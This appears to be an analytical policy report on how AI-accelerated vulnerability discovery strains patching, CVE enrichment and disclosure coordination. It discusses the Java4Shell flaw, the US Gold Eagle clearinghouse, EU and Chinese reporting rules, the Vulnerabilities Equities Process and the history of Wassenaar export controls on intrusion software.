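OpenJDK's developers had written a faster decoder for recent Intel and AMD processors. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, explains how it fails. If the input is 64 letter As followed by an equals sign, the code miscalculates a length and writes 64 bytes into a space that may hold only 50. The program then rejects the input, but it has already overwritten neighbouring memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who arranges what is stored next to that space can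 take control of the server. Calif demonstrated this on Keycloak, a widely used login system, without needing a password.

Calif's researcher Quang Luong found the Java4Shell flaw in an hour with an AI coding tool and built a working exploit in two more. The computing cost less than $200, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. Oracle released a fix on the day Calif published. But many products include their own copy of Java, and CISA told organisations to look for these as well as the copies they had installed themselves. A company can't always replace a bundled copy without the product maker's help. Two days after Oracle's release, attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw while Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*.

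This was the fourth Java update in 29 days, and two of the four were unscheduled. Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026) cites a survey of 300 US security leaders at companies that rely heavily on Java. Only 19% kept at least 90% of their live Java runtimes on the latest patch. The survey comes from Azul, which sells Java runtimes and benefits when customers worry about outdated ones, but even if the true figure were twice as high, most of these companies would still be exposed for weeks.

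By 30 November there had been no mass exploitation, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). This is partly because the flaw works only on certain processors and needs a different exploit for each product. Calif also withheld its exploits for particular products to give users time to upgrade. With patching just as incomplete, a flaw that worked the same way everywhere would have done more damage.

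### Fixes that never reach users

Developers normally make changes on a project's main branch, which will become the next major version. Users run released versions, which the project maintains on separate branches. A fix on the main branch reaches those users only if somebody copies it to the branch for their version, a step called backporting.

In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes scanning well-known open-source projects for security fixes that are on the main branch but missing from the latest release. He says he found thousands. Maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and many of the changes cited a security advisory by number. But they had forgotten to copy the fix to the release branch, or had set up an automatic label for backports and never used it, or had used it and not noticed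 that it failed.

Such a gap is close to ideal for attackers, because the project has publicly marked the flaw and shown how to repair it, while users who have installed the latest version believe they are safe. Nisimi hasn't broken down the thousands by severity, and some of the flaws may be hard to reach in the released version. But an attacker can easily run the same search he did. Projects can also easily check their own branches, so this is one of the few parts of the queue where a little AI work could remove a lot of risk.

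Older versions of a program can keep a flaw that the latest version no longer has, sometimes because someone rewrote the code years ago. If nobody filed a CVE record, scanners that check a company's software against the catalogue miss the flaw in the older versions. The software company Chainguard calls this a silent fix. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard reports that much of what AI models find is of this kind, because the models scan the software companies actually run, which is usually old. Projects reasonably refuse to repair versions they stopped maintaining long ago. Chainguard has started to publish patches and advisories for these versions itself, beginning with about fifty low-risk flaws. This will help users who can't upgrade, but attackers will also learn from each advisory where to look on machines whose owners don't read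 it.

### Ways to release more patches

Several proposed remedies add capacity at a stage that isn't the slowest. Sending a candidate patch with each report is the clearest case, because writing the fix is usually quick. Chainguard has taken in more than 40,000 findings since June, produced more than 2,000 patches, and found that disclosure was the hard part. The maintainer also has to understand the flaw to tell whether a supplied patch is right. Suppose a model repairs the compression library by rejecting any file whose stated length is above some limit. The file in the report no longer causes a crash, but a slightly smaller false length may still cause one, and another function may contain the same mistake.

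Public evidence on the quality of AI-written patches is thin. Mozilla's engineers valued the candidate patches that came with Anthropic's Firefox reports, but Mozilla has far more people to check them than most projects do. Chainguard reports how many patches it has produced but not how many maintainers accepted. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers fixes that maintainers released, but doesn't separate out those that began as Claude's drafts. Companies would provide much better evidence by publishing the share of patches that maintainers merge unchanged, the share they later withdraw, and the share that a second model can get around. Until they do, sending maintainers a working test environment, like the one curl received in September, seems more useful than sending a patch.

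For large batches of reports, Anthropic's policy provides for agreeing on a pace with the maintainer. This keeps the maintainer from being overwhelmed but doesn't lead to more patches. If a project can handle two reports a week and the finder has forty, the last one waits about twenty weeks, whether in the maintainer's inbox or in the finder's files. An agreed pace lets the finder send the worst flaws first, if its ratings are accurate, but the maintainer doesn't know what is waiting and can't ask anyone for help with it.

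Ranking flaws by how likely they are to be exploited helps most at the installation stage. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that teams should rank flaws by evidence of exploitation, whether the affected system is exposed, and how serious its failure would be, because severity scores alone put too many flaws at the top. In 2026 the catalogue has grown by about 316 records a day, and attackers are known to have used about four of them. A team that could identify those four in advance would have little urgent work. But the best evidence is a known attack, which comes too late for the first victims. Vendors also bundle their fixes, so a company can't install one of the thousand fixes in an update and leave out the others. Ranking therefore tells it which updates to install first but seldom lets it skip any. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*,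 makes the related point that the number of bugs fixed in an update doesn't give defenders what they need to manage the risk.

Ranking flaws helps maintainers less, because nobody has yet attacked the flaws in their private queue. They can still fix a flaw that anyone can reach over the internet before one that can be exploited only in an unusual configuration.

Paying maintainers adds capacity where it is short. Closing Anthropic's gap of 18 reports a day would take about 6,600 extra patches a year. At 16 hours each, including assessment and tests, that is work for 58 full-time engineers. Paying them $200,000 each would cost under $12 million a year, compared with the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered for Project Glasswing and the $4 million it gave to open-source security groups. The estimate is rough, and 16 hours may be too low for a subtle flaw. The harder problem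 is that 58 engineers would have to cover 680 projects, about 12 each. New people need months to learn unfamiliar code, and sensible maintainers don't let strangers change security-critical software straight away, so paying existing maintainers for more hours would probably help sooner than hiring newcomers.

The queue would also shrink if fewer new flaws entered it. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than they were writing them, which would mean that projects were working through an old and finite backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, replied that the backlog would refill unless developers scanned new code just as thoroughly before accepting it. Linus Torvalds said in early November that the flood of kernel patches seemed to have peaked, which is some evidence that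 Tarreau was right about the kernel. But the kernel has unusually many paid developers, and a project with two volunteers could take years to reach the same point.

### Whether more discovery makes users less safe

Finding more flaws might leave users worse off if maintainers can't patch them fast enough. The usual reply is that attackers would find the same flaws anyway.

A simple comparison shows what the dispute depends on. Let q be the chance that attackers would find and use a particular flaw by themselves if nobody reported it. Let r be the chance that they use it once it is public, and u the share of users who have installed the patch by then. If nobody reports the flaw, all users face the risk q. If someone reports it and the maintainer fixes and publishes it, only the users who haven't patched face the risk r. On average, discovery makes users safer when

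q > r × (1 − u)

If r is 1.4%, the share of published flaws that are exploited, and 60% of users patch in time, the right-hand side is about 0.56%. Discovery then helps if attackers had a better than 1 in 180 chance of finding and using the flaw on their own.

For heavily searched software, they probably did. At the rediscovery rate suggested for Samba, with one attacker for every ten people who would report a flaw, attackers would find it within a year about 15% of the time. If they used a tenth of the flaws they found, q would be 1.5% after one year, well above the threshold. For a library that few people search, the RAND rate and the same assumptions imply that q would grow by about 0.06 percentage points a year and take almost ten years to reach the 0.56% threshold. Flaws can last that long, as the 25-year-old one in curl did, but so much can change in ten years that the answer for such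 a library is close to a toss-up.

Better AI raises both q and r, and the balance depends on which rises faster. Google's analysts attribute this year's increase in exploitation mainly to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. One of them, Kelli Vanderlee, told Greig that attackers may find it more efficient to analyse patches and announcements with AI than to look for new flaws. Foojay reports that on 16 November Google also described attackers using a framework that compares code before and after a patch, then writes and runs the exploit without human help. This evidence supports those who worry about discovery. If r doubled to 2.8% while q stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 1.1%. Discovery would still be worthwhile for Samba, but not for the little-searched library.

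Faster installation has a larger effect. If 90% of users patched in time instead of 60%, the threshold would fall from 0.56% to 0.14%, and discovery would be worthwhile for nearly any software that attackers have some interest in. The model leaves out at least one drawback, that each minor report takes up time the maintainer could have spent on a serious one. It also assumes that users have a patch to install.

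Anthropic's shorter deadlines will make that last assumption less likely to hold from January 2027. Outside firms had reviewed about 37% of the reports it sent. If deadlines apply only to reviewed reports, and reports keep arriving at the recent rate, about eight a day will get a deadline of 30 or 45 days. Maintainers have been releasing about three known patches a day. Even if all of these fixed flaws in reviewed reports, more than four flaws a day, or about 140 a month, would still be unpatched at their deadline unless maintainers speed up or Anthropic makes exceptions. Maintainers would have judged some of these flaws harmless. For the others u would be zero, and publication would help users only if it made the maintainer work faster or told users which feature to switch off.

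## Government clearinghouses and reporting duties

Finders and maintainers need outside help to do several jobs well. One is tracking down a maintainer who doesn't respond, for which Anthropic turns to coordinators such as CERT/CC. Governments have offered to do more of this work, and some have made it compulsory to report to them.

### What a coordinator can do

If researchers at five companies find the missing length check in the invented compression library in the same month, the volunteer has to read five reports to learn that they describe the same mistake. A coordinator who had all five could send her one, with the best test case attached. Ken Williams of Broadcom described similar duplication at a forum on AI in July 2026. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), he said that companies find a flaw internally and then receive reports of it from outsiders months later.

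A coordinator also helps when many companies ship the same code. If twelve vendors bundle the same library and each wants to talk to all the others, they need 66 one-on-one conversations. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, the group moved these cases into one shared space so that vendors could talk to each other directly and the coordinator would have less moderating to do. In 2020 it built a platform for this called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment.

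People disagree more about ranking vulnerabilities. A government may know which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, and can tell a maintainer with forty reports which to fix first. But Katie Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that no central office can give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the same patching order and be right for all three. By her count, two or three of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on ranking updates depend on the organisation. A central ranking should therefore be more useful to the people who write patches than to those who install them. Sometimes it isn't very useful to either group, because engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it, as Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE forum.

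If the maintainer can't be reached, a coordinator may find someone else to write a patch. Otherwise, it can at least make sure the flaw gets a CVE record that users can look up.

### The CVE Program and the National Vulnerability Database

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the CVE Program with funding from CISA, which kept the program going in April 2025 with a last-minute contract extension. Hundreds of numbering authorities assign CVE identifiers, and authorities of last resort handle flaws in software that no other authority covers.

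The National Vulnerability Database belongs to a different agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff take each CVE record and add a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products, a step they call enrichment. A hospital's security software uses the product list to compare published flaws with the programs the hospital has installed. If nobody has filled in the list, the software may give no warning about the compression library, even though a CVE record describes the flaw in plain English.

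NIST has responded to the 2026 volumes by doing less for some records. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) reports that NIST acknowledged in April that it could no longer keep pace and was moving to risk-based triage. Submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, then doubled this year. An advisory from Tech Jack Solutions (2026) told security teams to find at least one other source of scores and product names for newly published records. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on making its vulnerability database ready for AI.

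Models could do some of the enrichment. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the CVE forum that they produce more useful severity ratings when they judge each component of a CVSS score against its definition than when asked only for a number. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found models less reliable at choosing the exact category of weakness, though they often get the general family right. A person would still have to check the results, but that takes less time than doing the enrichment from scratch.

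The CVE Program has so far mostly held consultations. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its forum on AI and vulnerability reports. In a survey, many reported backlogs and burnout, and some were seeing ten times as many reports as before. Researchers tended to say that automation had helped them, while open-source maintainers reported little relief. The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are, because respondents had chosen to attend the event and the organisers called the survey a beta test.

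Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum that nobody should panic about a growing catalogue, because the programme exists only to give flaws names. That is a fair response to headlines about the total, but a weaker one to the problem Daniel Larson of CISA described, which is that the names may be late or wrong. An authority of last resort relies on the supplier to confirm a flaw, and an overloaded supplier may not do so before the disclosure date. The authority then has to choose between publishing a record it isn't sure of and leaving users without one. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the number. Anthropic's shorter deadlines will probably make such cases more common from January. Participants supported better data standards but reached no clear consensus on larger changes to the programme.

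### How Gold Eagle works

The US government's larger experiment is a clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports of flaws from many sources and passes them on. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It was meant to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and validate flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. Participation is voluntary, as it is in the order's scheme for reviewing new AI models before release.

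On 14 July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. It is based in the Treasury, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War. The order also gave the NSA director a consulting role in setting it up. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials said a team of industry and government engineers would triage and fix the flaws, and that the search for them would use closed models such as Mythos.

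Reports were to enter through VINCE, where software would sort them and analysts at CERT/CC would decide which needed coordinated disclosure. On 14 August CISA published a fact sheet on the software, which takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, validates them and removes duplicates. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (Wiley Rein, 2026) notes that CISA tells people with an ordinary report to keep using VINCE. So the part of Gold Eagle that the government has described in any detail is a filter in front of an existing disclosure service. This is much less than the order asked for, though a filter is what overloaded maintainers most need.

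On 17 September CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. The new system automates part of the work of publishing advisories and gives CISA better figures on its cases, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that active cases were to move over within weeks while old ones stayed in VINCE. Researchers who used to file reports on a university's server now file them on a federal agency's, which may matter to some, particularly those abroad.

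### What Gold Eagle cannot compel

Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, and vendors that receive its reports do not have to write patches. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the launch left open, including how long findings would stay among participants and whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. Project Glasswing's partners faced the second question in the spring, before Anthropic changed their terms.

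The order provides for binding directives, but only to federal civilian agencies. When CISA added the two PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the last week of October, those agencies had until Thursday of that week to install the patches, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). A bank or a water company running the same version of PHP had no such deadline. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, says that even agencies bound by the catalogue, which has more than 1,600 entries, are already missing deadlines because coordination doesn't supply the engineers or the maintenance windows.

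Companies also have reasons to stay away from Gold Eagle. A lawyer quoted by Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warned that a bank that reports its flaws there could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share threat information some protection from both. Congress had already let that law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, and the extension in force at Gold Eagle's launch ran only to 30 September 2026. A White House official told reporters in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Company lawyers are unlikely to approve sharing unpatched flaws while the protection depends on repeated short-term extensions.

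### The arguments over Gold Eagle

Government officials say that companies and agencies waste effort scanning the same software, and that one office can validate findings, rank them and send the results to everyone affected. Small operators stand to gain the most. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that sharing would help local governments that can't find or assess software flaws themselves. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements the private efforts rather than replacing them.

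Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse which validated findings, removed duplicates and routed fixes would have real value "if it is executed well". She is doubtful about the scanning because Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who join, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like. She thinks avoiding duplicate scans among federal agencies is a more realistic gain.

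Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse because private companies are doing the work well and Congress had already given the government's share to CISA. He would restaff CISA, which he says the administration hollowed out. Private clearinghouses include the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Each can remove only the duplicates it receives, so if two researchers report the same flaw to different clearinghouses, the maintainer still hears about it twice. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until that order is settled, a new clearinghouse may add to the confusion.

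Moussouris said in August that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She advised against attempting too much. If Gold Eagle received only the 21 flaws a day that Anthropic was reporting to maintainers, and each took an analyst four hours, the work would occupy 15 people full-time, which a government can afford. Spending four hours on every flaw entering the CVE catalogue would take about 220 people, so the clearinghouse will have to turn most flaws away or rely on its software to assess them.

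Her most serious objection is that a store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target. Its value to a thief depends on how many flaws it holds at once, and Anthropic alone had reported a few thousand that were still unpatched in November. That month, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau took some systems offline after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). The incident is little evidence of how well Gold Eagle is defended, but it shows that attackers target the Treasury. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by keeping only a short description of each flaw and leaving the working exploit with the finder, though its software would then have less to validate.

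These arguments can't be settled on results yet. The administration doesn't appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates, or how many led to a patch. In July Moussouris urged the government to record repair rates and patching times before the programme started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. A fair baseline would now be hard to reconstruct because the number of flaws and the speed of patching have changed so much since the summer.

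### Reporting as a legal duty

The European Union and China make companies report. Their laws are sometimes mentioned together, but they cover very different sets of flaws.

| | Gold Eagle | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Makers of products with digital elements sold in the EU | Providers of network products in China |
| Which flaws | Any that participants choose to send | Those that attackers are actively exploiting | Any the provider finds or learns of |
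| First report due | No deadline | 24 hours | 2 days |
| Who receives it | The clearinghouse | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Penalty | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law |

The EU reporting duty, set out in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, has applied since 11 September 2026. If a German company sells backup software that contains the compression library and gets reliable evidence at nine on a Monday morning that a criminal has used the flaw against a customer, it must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday. By nine on Thursday it must send a fuller notice covering the flaw, the attack and what users can do. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The volunteer who gives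 the library away has no such duty, because the Act covers commercial activity. The article that sets the fines doesn't apply until December 2027, so there is little to enforce the duty for its first fifteen months.

If an AI company had reported the same flaw to the German firm with no sign of an attack, the firm would not have to tell the authorities. This limits the number of reports, since attackers use only a small share of published flaws. But every maker reports separately, so one exploited flaw in a popular library could lead to hundreds of notices, and ENISA's reporting platform will need to match duplicates too. The duty also starts too late to help with triage, because attackers are already using the flaw by then.

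Another part of the Act may do more for maintainers. Some companies now fix a flaw in their own copy of a component without telling its maintainer. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, will have to report it to the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written.

China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2021, apply even to flaws that nobody has attacked. Providers must report a flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days, fix it promptly and tell users. Finders generally may not publish before a patch exists, and they may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai who found the missing length check could therefore write to the volunteer in another country, but couldn't bring in CERT/CC if the volunteer didn't answer.

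In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in many Java programs, and followed standard coordinated disclosure practice by privately telling the Apache project, which maintains it. Because Alibaba hadn't made Log4j, it was unclear whether the two-day reporting duty for providers applied to it. The ministry still suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly. Any Chinese company that finds a flaw in foreign software now has a strong reason to tell the ministry at about the same time as the maintainer.

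### When a government holds unpatched flaws

A government that learns of a flaw before there is a patch can warn people or use the flaw to break into an adversary's computers. It has that choice more often as it collects more reports.

The concern about China is the best documented. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the industry ministry pass to the national emergency response centre, and from there to partners that include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules might be contributing to an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. Neither the report nor Microsoft showed that a particular flaw had gone from a compulsory report into an attack, which outsiders could rarely observe. But the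 Ministry of State Security does have access to the reported flaws, and most intelligence services would use it.

In 2023, more than fifty security experts warned in an open letter that Europe's 24-hour rule would give dozens of government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws. Lawmakers kept the deadline but let the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries on security grounds, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. The rule also limits the harm by covering only exploited flaws. Because at least one attacker already has them, these flaws are more likely to be patched soon and less useful to an intelligence service that reads the reports.

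Gold Eagle could collect flaws that nobody has exploited, from companies that sent them in to get them fixed. The executive order doesn't specify whether the NSA, which both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, may use these reports. The 2015 information-sharing law limits agencies to using the information they receive mainly for cybersecurity and certain serious crimes, but that protection lasts only as long as the law does. The government would give up very little by publicly promising that the clearinghouse will send every valid report to the maintainer, with no exception for intelligence use, since it can search for flaws itself.

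### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for flaws that its own agencies discover. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current charter in November 2017, a few months after the harm from keeping flaws secret had become public. The NSA had held an exploit for a Windows flaw for years. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including those of British hospitals.

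An agency that finds a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and agree with the submitting agency's recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. If they don't agree, their experts have seven more business days to reach a consensus. After that, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Defense and the CIA, decides by majority vote. It weighs how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work. When the board chooses disclosure, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days if possible. Once a year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

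The procedure could take four weeks, not counting the vote, which was a reasonable amount of time for a few dozen flaws. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through it, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. It didn't say how many it was still withholding. An agency with a good model could now produce more than 39 candidate flaws in an afternoon, and the board can't discuss each one.

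In June, Rapid7 presented the White House with a policy paper that calls for updating the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and investing more in the CVE Program and the NVD. An older bill, the PATCH Act of 2017, would have written the process into law and made the Department of Homeland Security its chair. Congress didn't pass it, so a president can still change or abandon the charter at will. Neither proposal settles how to handle flaws that AI finds in bulk.

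The most useful change would be to test first whether others could find the same flaw. Agencies could run the test suggested for maintainers, using commercially available models, and send any flaw those models find directly to the vendor. Keeping such a flaw secret leaves American users exposed to anyone who subscribes to one of the models. The board would then have time for the few flaws that only the government's best tools can find. Annual review is too slow for these. On the estimate based on Samba's duplicates, an attacker is nearly four times as likely to find a given flaw within a year as within three months. A quarterly review would catch more of the flaws that others have since found, especially if someone reran the test each time a stronger model came out.

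Congress could also require the government to publish how many flaws it keeps secret and for how long. The current count of disclosures can rise because agencies are finding more flaws, even if they are keeping a larger share of them secret.

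## The 2013 export control on intrusion software and why its first form failed

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control tools that exploit software flaws by adding entries on "intrusion software" to their common list of dual-use items. The United States took more than eight years to bring a version of those entries into force. Its first attempt, in 2015, would have required security researchers to apply for licences for work that protects users. It drew so many objections that the government went back to the other members to change the text.

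### The spyware trade

By 2013 several companies were selling governments software for breaking into people's phones and computers. The best known were FinFisher, once part of the Gamma Group, and Hacking Team, from Milan. Their programs hid on a target's device, copied passwords and chats, took screenshots, and could record through the microphone and camera. Maurer and Morgus point out in *Exporting Surveillance* that domestic surveillance used to require a heavy police presence and many informants. With spyware, a small office could follow people anywhere, including exiles abroad.

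After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied them with surveillance and censorship equipment. France and Britain then proposed controls to the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, the British proposal covered "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". The name members chose, "intrusion software", echoes the "offensive IT intrusion" advertised by FinFisher and its competitors. Members also agreed to control equipment that analyses the internet traffic of a whole country, but that entry caused much less trouble.

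### Which software counts

A program has to pass two tests to count as intrusion software. The first is that somebody built or altered it specifically to escape the notice of monitoring tools or to get past protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, watch what happens on a device. Protective countermeasures make hostile code harder to run. Examples are sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated area, and address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the contents of memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is.

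The program must also do at least one of two things: extract or change data on the device, or alter the normal course of another program so that instructions from outside can run. The device can be a computer or anything else that connects to a network, including phones and smart meters. The definition excludes debuggers, tools for working out how a compiled program functions, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software, and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover equipment.

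The malformed file that crashes the invented compression library is therefore not intrusion software, because it doesn't bypass any protections or run outside instructions. An exploit for the same flaw would qualify if it got past the computer's memory protections and started another program. The definition thus covers much of the code researchers write to prove that a flaw is serious. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, observe that it implicitly brought vulnerabilities and exploits under export rules for the first time.

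The definition omits consent and purpose. A tester hired by a bank to attack its network and secret police reading a dissident's messages can both use software that meets the definition's two criteria. Most of the later trouble came from this omission.

### Controls on everything around the spyware

The 2013 entries applied to systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to technology for developing intrusion software. They did not require a licence for intrusion software itself. "Technology" here means technical data and assistance, such as design documents or a consultant's advice.

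Collin Anderson, a computer scientist who studies internet controls, went through the companies' brochures and manuals to work out which products needed a licence. *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* concludes that the programs installed on a target's phone, FinFisher's FinSpy and Hacking Team's RCS, did not. The servers that collected the stolen data and the consoles that officers used to control the programs did need one. The control also covered FinFly ISP and the Network Injector, which slip spyware into a target's ordinary downloads, and FinUSB, which is for officers with physical access to the computer. A customer who received FinSpy without any of these would have had little use for it.

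Building the control this way avoids a practical problem. If the entries had covered the spyware itself, an antivirus company might have needed a licence to send a captured sample to its laboratory abroad, and a journalist could arguably have become an exporter by crossing a border with an infected phone. The design also suits the way spyware is sold. Anderson points out that vendors integrate their systems into a customer's network and keep updating them for years. A vendor can therefore see much of what its customer is doing, and the customer can't easily pass the system on. This gives a licensing authority more leverage than it has over most software, which a buyer can copy and resell.

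### Three exports under the 2013 text

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds the missing length check and emails the library's maintainer in Norway. She attaches a file that crashes the program, an exploit that runs code despite the computer's protections, and two pages of notes on how to make the exploit work reliably on different systems. The crashing file isn't intrusion software. The exploit probably is, but intrusion software itself needs no licence. The notes do need one, because they are technology for developing intrusion software, unless she has published them or they count as basic scientific research.

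A penetration test is an attack that an organisation orders on its own systems to find out whether a real one would succeed. Testers use products that generate and deliver exploits, which the control describes almost word for word. Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts software that is free to the public, or that anyone can buy through ordinary retail channels and use without substantial help from the seller. Anderson therefore puts Metasploit, a widely used testing tool, outside the control. But a company that checks its customers before selling them a powerful tool is no longer selling through unrestricted retail channels, so this sensible precaution could bring the product back under control.

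The control's wording best fits the sale of spyware. When a vendor sells a complete system to a security service, the servers, consoles and infection equipment all need a licence. The vendor can't claim the retail exemption, because it sells only to governments and its products depend on staying out of public view.

### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS published its draft of the American version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, whether the buyer was a British bank or the Kazakh security service.

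The usual exceptions would not have applied, apart from some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS also withdrew the American version of the mass-market exemption, explaining that this matched its treatment of encryption, which many security products contain. Applicants would have had to disclose any rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) or zero-day capability, or describe how they kept it out. BIS could have asked for the relevant source code.

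BIS proposed to look favourably on sales to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, to commercial partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged other applications case by case, with human rights as one consideration. But it proposed a "policy of presumptive denial" for anything that had or supported rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities. Every newly found flaw starts out as a zero-day, so the presumption would have applied to the tools and notes that help researchers demonstrate new flaws.

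BIS also read the control on technology broadly, writing that it included proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers. Two months earlier Anderson, a specialist who supported the control, had listed private research on exploits among the things the same wording did not cover. Since Anderson and the agency that would enforce the control disagreed on this, a security company's lawyers had little chance of advising its staff with confidence.

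BIS said it did not know what impact the rule would have. It published the rule only as a proposal and asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It expected to issue broad licences that would make up for the missing exceptions. This might have helped large companies, but it offered nothing definite to a lone researcher with a flaw to report.

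### What the critics objected to

Google answered that it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers around the world discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and in person. Its main demand was that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to get it fixed.

Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, gave the most detailed technical criticism. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so explaining an unpublished attack to them in his laboratory could have been a deemed export. The exemption for fundamental research would not always have helped, because it excludes research that nobody may publish. Manufacturers often let researchers examine a product only under a non-disclosure agreement, as they did for his group's work on electricity grid devices.

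BIS had tried to reassure researchers in published answers, which Bratus (2015) rebutted line by line. BIS said that sending somebody an exploit sample, a proof of concept, or information about a vulnerability and its causes would need no licence, but that information on how to make an exploit that reliably defeats protections would. Bratus replied that a detailed account of what causes an unknown flaw is exactly the knowledge that lets someone exploit it. Vendors also give low priority to flaws that existing protections already stop, and want to know about those that can still be exploited. The proposal would thus have burdened the most useful reports and left weak ones alone. Maintainers' experience in 2026 supports his argument, since reports with working evidence are the ones they can act on quickly.

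The exemption for published information made this worse. Under the proposal, a researcher could have posted her notes online, where any attacker could read them, without a licence, but she might have needed one to send the same notes privately to a foreign maintainer. Even a month's wait for a licence would have used up a third of the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allowed vendors. The rule would therefore have given researchers a reason to prefer full disclosure to coordinated disclosure, the opposite of what the government wanted.

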